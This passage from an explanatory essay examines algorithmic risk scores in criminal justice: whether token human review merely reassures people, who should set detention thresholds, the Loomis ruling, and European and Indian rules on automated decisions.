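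Nobody can punish a machine for a bad ruling, but American judges are rarely punished for one either. They are immune from claims for damages over their rulings, even very bad ones. They answer for a decision mainly by giving reasons and facing appeal, and in rare cases by losing their jobs. People could also appeal against a machine's ruling, and a court could stop using the machine. But no one would have looked at the defendant, decided that the sentence was right and put their name to it. The philosophers think this matters even if the sentence is correct, while it makes no difference under Volokh's test.

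### Why a human reviewer reassures people

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested how the public sees these arrangements. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say.

People tend to see a machine's decisions as less fair than a human's. Adding a human reviewer eliminated this gap, even when the reviewer barely examined the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a token human check makes a badly flawed algorithm look legitimate.

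Public fairness ratings can't establish that a procedure is fair. Suppose an algorithm wrongly detains 100 people, and a court then appoints a judge who reviews each recommendation for a few seconds and approves them all. The same 100 people are in jail for the same reasons, but the experiments suggest that most of the public would now think the process as fair as an ordinary hearing. Conversely, people may distrust a machine that makes fewer mistakes than the judge it replaced.

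A court could test how well its judges catch bad recommendations by planting 50 that it knows to be wrong in closed cases and counting how many the judges reject. If they reject only three, their review provides little protection. The test works best for plain errors, such as listing someone else's conviction on the defendant's record, because people have to agree that the recommendation is wrong.

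Perceived fairness still matters in itself. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that people are more willing to obey the law when they believe the authorities treat them fairly. But a court that cares mainly about public confidence has little reason to pay for careful review if a token check reassures people just as well. A national average would also tend to hide the remaining doubts of Black liberals, though a court might be jailing members of that group more often than others.

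### Who should set the error costs?

Even a careful judge who makes the final decision may rely on a threshold that someone else chose. Somebody has to set *a* and *b*, the weights given to detaining a harmless person and to releasing someone who offends, and choose a measure of fairness. The main candidates are the legislature, the courts, the company that sells the system and a panel of citizens.

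Legislatures have the best claim to authority, because voters can remove their members. A statute could say that a wrongful release counts as four times as bad as a wrongful detention, which under the earlier formula means detaining people whose risk is above 20%. But legislators have little incentive to be so clear, since few would want to defend jailing four harmless people at that threshold to stop one offender. They can more easily require a "low-risk" rating and let a department decide what that means, as Louisiana did with TIGER. A majority may also choose a harsh ratio because it expects the harm to fall on other people.

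Satterthwaite wants judges to decide whether courts use AI and which tools they use. A government that controlled the tools could use them to control the courts. She describes Chinese systems that evaluate judges' decisions and give them an incentive to conform to the model's outputs. Poland assigns cases with a system whose source code is unpublished, and a single draw gave one judge 56 cases and others few or none.

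Her argument is much stronger for choosing tools than for setting error costs. Suppose one court treats the two errors as equally bad, which gives a threshold of 50%, while the court in the next town uses 20%. The first court would release a defendant with a 30% risk, and the second would jail the same person. A supreme court could impose one ratio on both, but that choice would look more like legislation.

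Companies have the weakest claim to choose the values, but they often choose them by default. COMPAS scores are deciles, which rank people against a comparison group in ten equal bands. Since scores of 8 to 10 count as high, about 30% of that group will be labelled high risk however rarely its members offend. Someone who takes "high risk" to mean dangerous may not realise this. Satterthwaite warns that theories of justice should not be imposed "through stealth or accident" by a tool that seems neutral. She adds that there are few suppliers, and that trade secrets can prevent courts from learning how a product works.

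Members of a citizens' panel, chosen at random and given time to hear evidence, have less to fear than a politician from a headline about one released offender. But they will disagree, and the organisers must decide how to combine their answers. Suppose 100 members say how many times worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful detention. Thirty say the two are equally bad, 40 say four times, and 30 say 99 times.

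| How organisers combine the answers | Threshold for detention |
|---|---|
| Average the 100 ratios (31.6) | 3% |
| Take the middle answer (4) | 20% |
| Convert each answer to a threshold, then average | 23% |

The same answers could lead a court to detain almost everybody or to release most defendants, depending on how they are combined. Averaging the ratios gives the 30 most cautious people nearly all the influence, whereas the median would stay the same if those people had answered 10 instead of 99. Organisers should therefore choose how to combine the answers before they see the results.

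In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI system and vote on one another's suggestions. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers turned the statements that had broad support into a list of principles and trained a language model to follow it. This model did about as well on language and mathematics as one they had trained on principles Anthropic had written, and it showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics.

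The method relied on agreement, which limits its use for sentencing. Participants fell into two broad groups of opinion, and the organisers kept statements that both supported. The groups split over whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, so the final list did not settle that question. But a detention threshold depends on the answer, and a court that needs a threshold can't skip the question just because people disagree.

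The best arrangement is probably a combination. A panel could recommend a range and give its reasons, the legislature could vote on a figure within that range, and judges could depart from the figure in unusual cases. The company would build the system to that specification. Identifiable politicians would then be responsible for a bad figure, and voters could hold them to account.

### Secret scores and the Loomis ruling

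The best-known American ruling on risk scores left these choices largely with the supplier. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis. Prosecutors had accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied, but he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. COMPAS rated him high risk. The trial judge mentioned the score when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

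Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because the company kept its weights secret, which prevented him from challenging the score's accuracy. He also objected that it described groups of offenders rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he could check the facts that went into the score, since they came from his criminal record and his own answers.

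To challenge a score, a defendant needs to know how it weighs the facts as well as whether the facts are correct. A young defendant with two convictions may know that his age and record were entered correctly and still not know which of them put him in the high band. Virginia's worksheet showed the points, so critics could see how heavily the score counted youth, but Loomis had no such worksheet.

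The court did limit how judges may use the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report containing a COMPAS score must include a warning that the method is secret, that the score is based on group data and that some studies have questioned how it treats minority offenders. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

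A judge can easily satisfy these limits on paper. If she was leaning towards probation until she saw a score of 9, she can still truthfully cite the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record. Nobody else would know whether those reasons would have been enough to rule out probation without the score, and the judge might not either.

### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the person explicitly consents, when a contract makes the decision necessary, or when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards.

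The words "based solely" seemed to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and the agency would not tell her how it had weighted the facts about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

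The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would leave a gap, because the bank making the decision could not explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would not count as having decided anything. In a 2025 case about another credit company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a system used their data, which is similar to what Loomis had requested and been denied. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's rights.

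The GDPR covers benefit agencies, but a separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, applies instead when police, prosecutors and prisons deal with crime. The directive prohibits harmful decisions based solely on automated processing unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. The SCHUFA ruling interpreted the GDPR, so a court would still have to decide whether its reasoning applies to a prison's risk score.

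The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes AI that helps a judicial authority research the facts and the law and apply the law to the facts. The European Commission gives the example of a system that drafts decisions in small claims cases, and says such a system is too close to the decision to qualify for any exception. Systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits are also high-risk, as are many that law enforcement authorities use to predict reoffending. Since February 2025 the Act has banned using AI to predict, from profiling or personality traits alone, that a person will commit a crime.

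Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and design the systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse their output. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July, days before the deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for systems used in courts, benefits and law enforcement is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

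The Act does not set an error ratio or a fairness measure. A developer could meet every requirement and still build a system around a threshold that most people would reject. The Act also excludes simple rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging formula would probably fall outside it. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions could apply to such a formula because it covers automated processing of any kind.

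### Court guidelines and India's proposed ban

Many judges started using AI before their courts had any rules for it. In a 2023 survey cited by Satterthwaite, UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, found that 44% of judges and other court staff had used AI for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines. UNESCO has since published its own non-binding guidelines, launched in London on 4 December 2025. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that they contain 15 principles and emphasise human oversight and auditing. The same week, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), which are also non-binding.

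India's draft goes much further and would ban AI risk scoring in court processes for any purpose, including bail, flight risk, reoffending and witness credibility. No authority could relax the ban. A model could still give advice on a sentence, but the judge would have to evaluate the question independently. The official who used the system would be "exclusively" accountable, and could not blame the system's opacity or a *hallucination*, a plausible but false statement by a model.

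The draft requires officials to take reasonable care to verify what an AI system produces, but it lets the responsible official skip verification by recording reasons in writing. An overworked judge could therefore rely on an unchecked summary. She would still be accountable for the ruling, but that would help the defendant only if someone found the mistake in the summary. The draft also tells courts to presume in favour of adopting AI responsibly, which would increase the pressure to use it.

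These rules were not yet in force in late 2026. Chief Justice Surya Kant still called them a draft when he spoke in Samarkand, according to The Tribune's *Need to balance AI-driven judicial transformation with constitutional values*. Each high court would also choose its own starting date, according to The Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts*. Some high courts have acted sooner. ThePrint's *Gujarat HC bars AI use in decision-making, judgment drafting* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Gujarat High Court prohibited the use of AI in considering bail and sentencing and in drafting judgments. Its policy treats violations as misconduct.

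### Which rules would reach a binding score?

Suppose a prison department adopts a score like TIGER, under which anyone not rated low-risk can't apply for parole. The rules differ in whom they cover and what they require.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Effect on a score that settles the decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Wisconsin judges at sentencing | Forbids it, but the judge need only give other reasons |
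| GDPR, Article 22 | EU benefit agencies and companies | Forbids it unless an exception applies |
| Law Enforcement Directive | EU police, prosecutors and prisons | Forbids it unless a law allows it and provides for human intervention |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Makers and users of high-risk AI in the EU | No outright ban, but overseers must be able to reverse the result |
| India's draft | Courts, tribunals and some commissions | Bans AI risk scores, even as advice |
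| UNESCO's guidelines | Courts that choose to follow them | Recommends human oversight |

In Europe, the Law Enforcement Directive would probably cover the prison department's score. A prisoner could ask for a person to intervene, and European data protection authorities say that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. An official who could only check the computer's arithmetic would not be enough. The AI Act would support the prisoner's case, since a statute that barred anyone from reversing the score would conflict with the purpose of designing the system for human oversight.

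In the United States, *Loomis* would not help, because it concerns judges who are free to ignore a score and applies only in Wisconsin. The US Supreme Court held in 1979 that the Constitution gives prisoners no right to parole. This is one reason the possible challenge to Louisiana's rule relies on the ban on increasing a punishment after the crime. That ban would not help people who offend after such a rule takes effect.

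India's draft would stop a judge from consulting the score at a bail hearing, but it does not cover welfare offices and might not apply to the prison department, which is not a court. It also defines AI as a machine-based system that learns and makes inferences, so the ban might not apply if a clerk added up points on a paper form, as officials do in Virginia, even if a computer had worked out the points beforehand.
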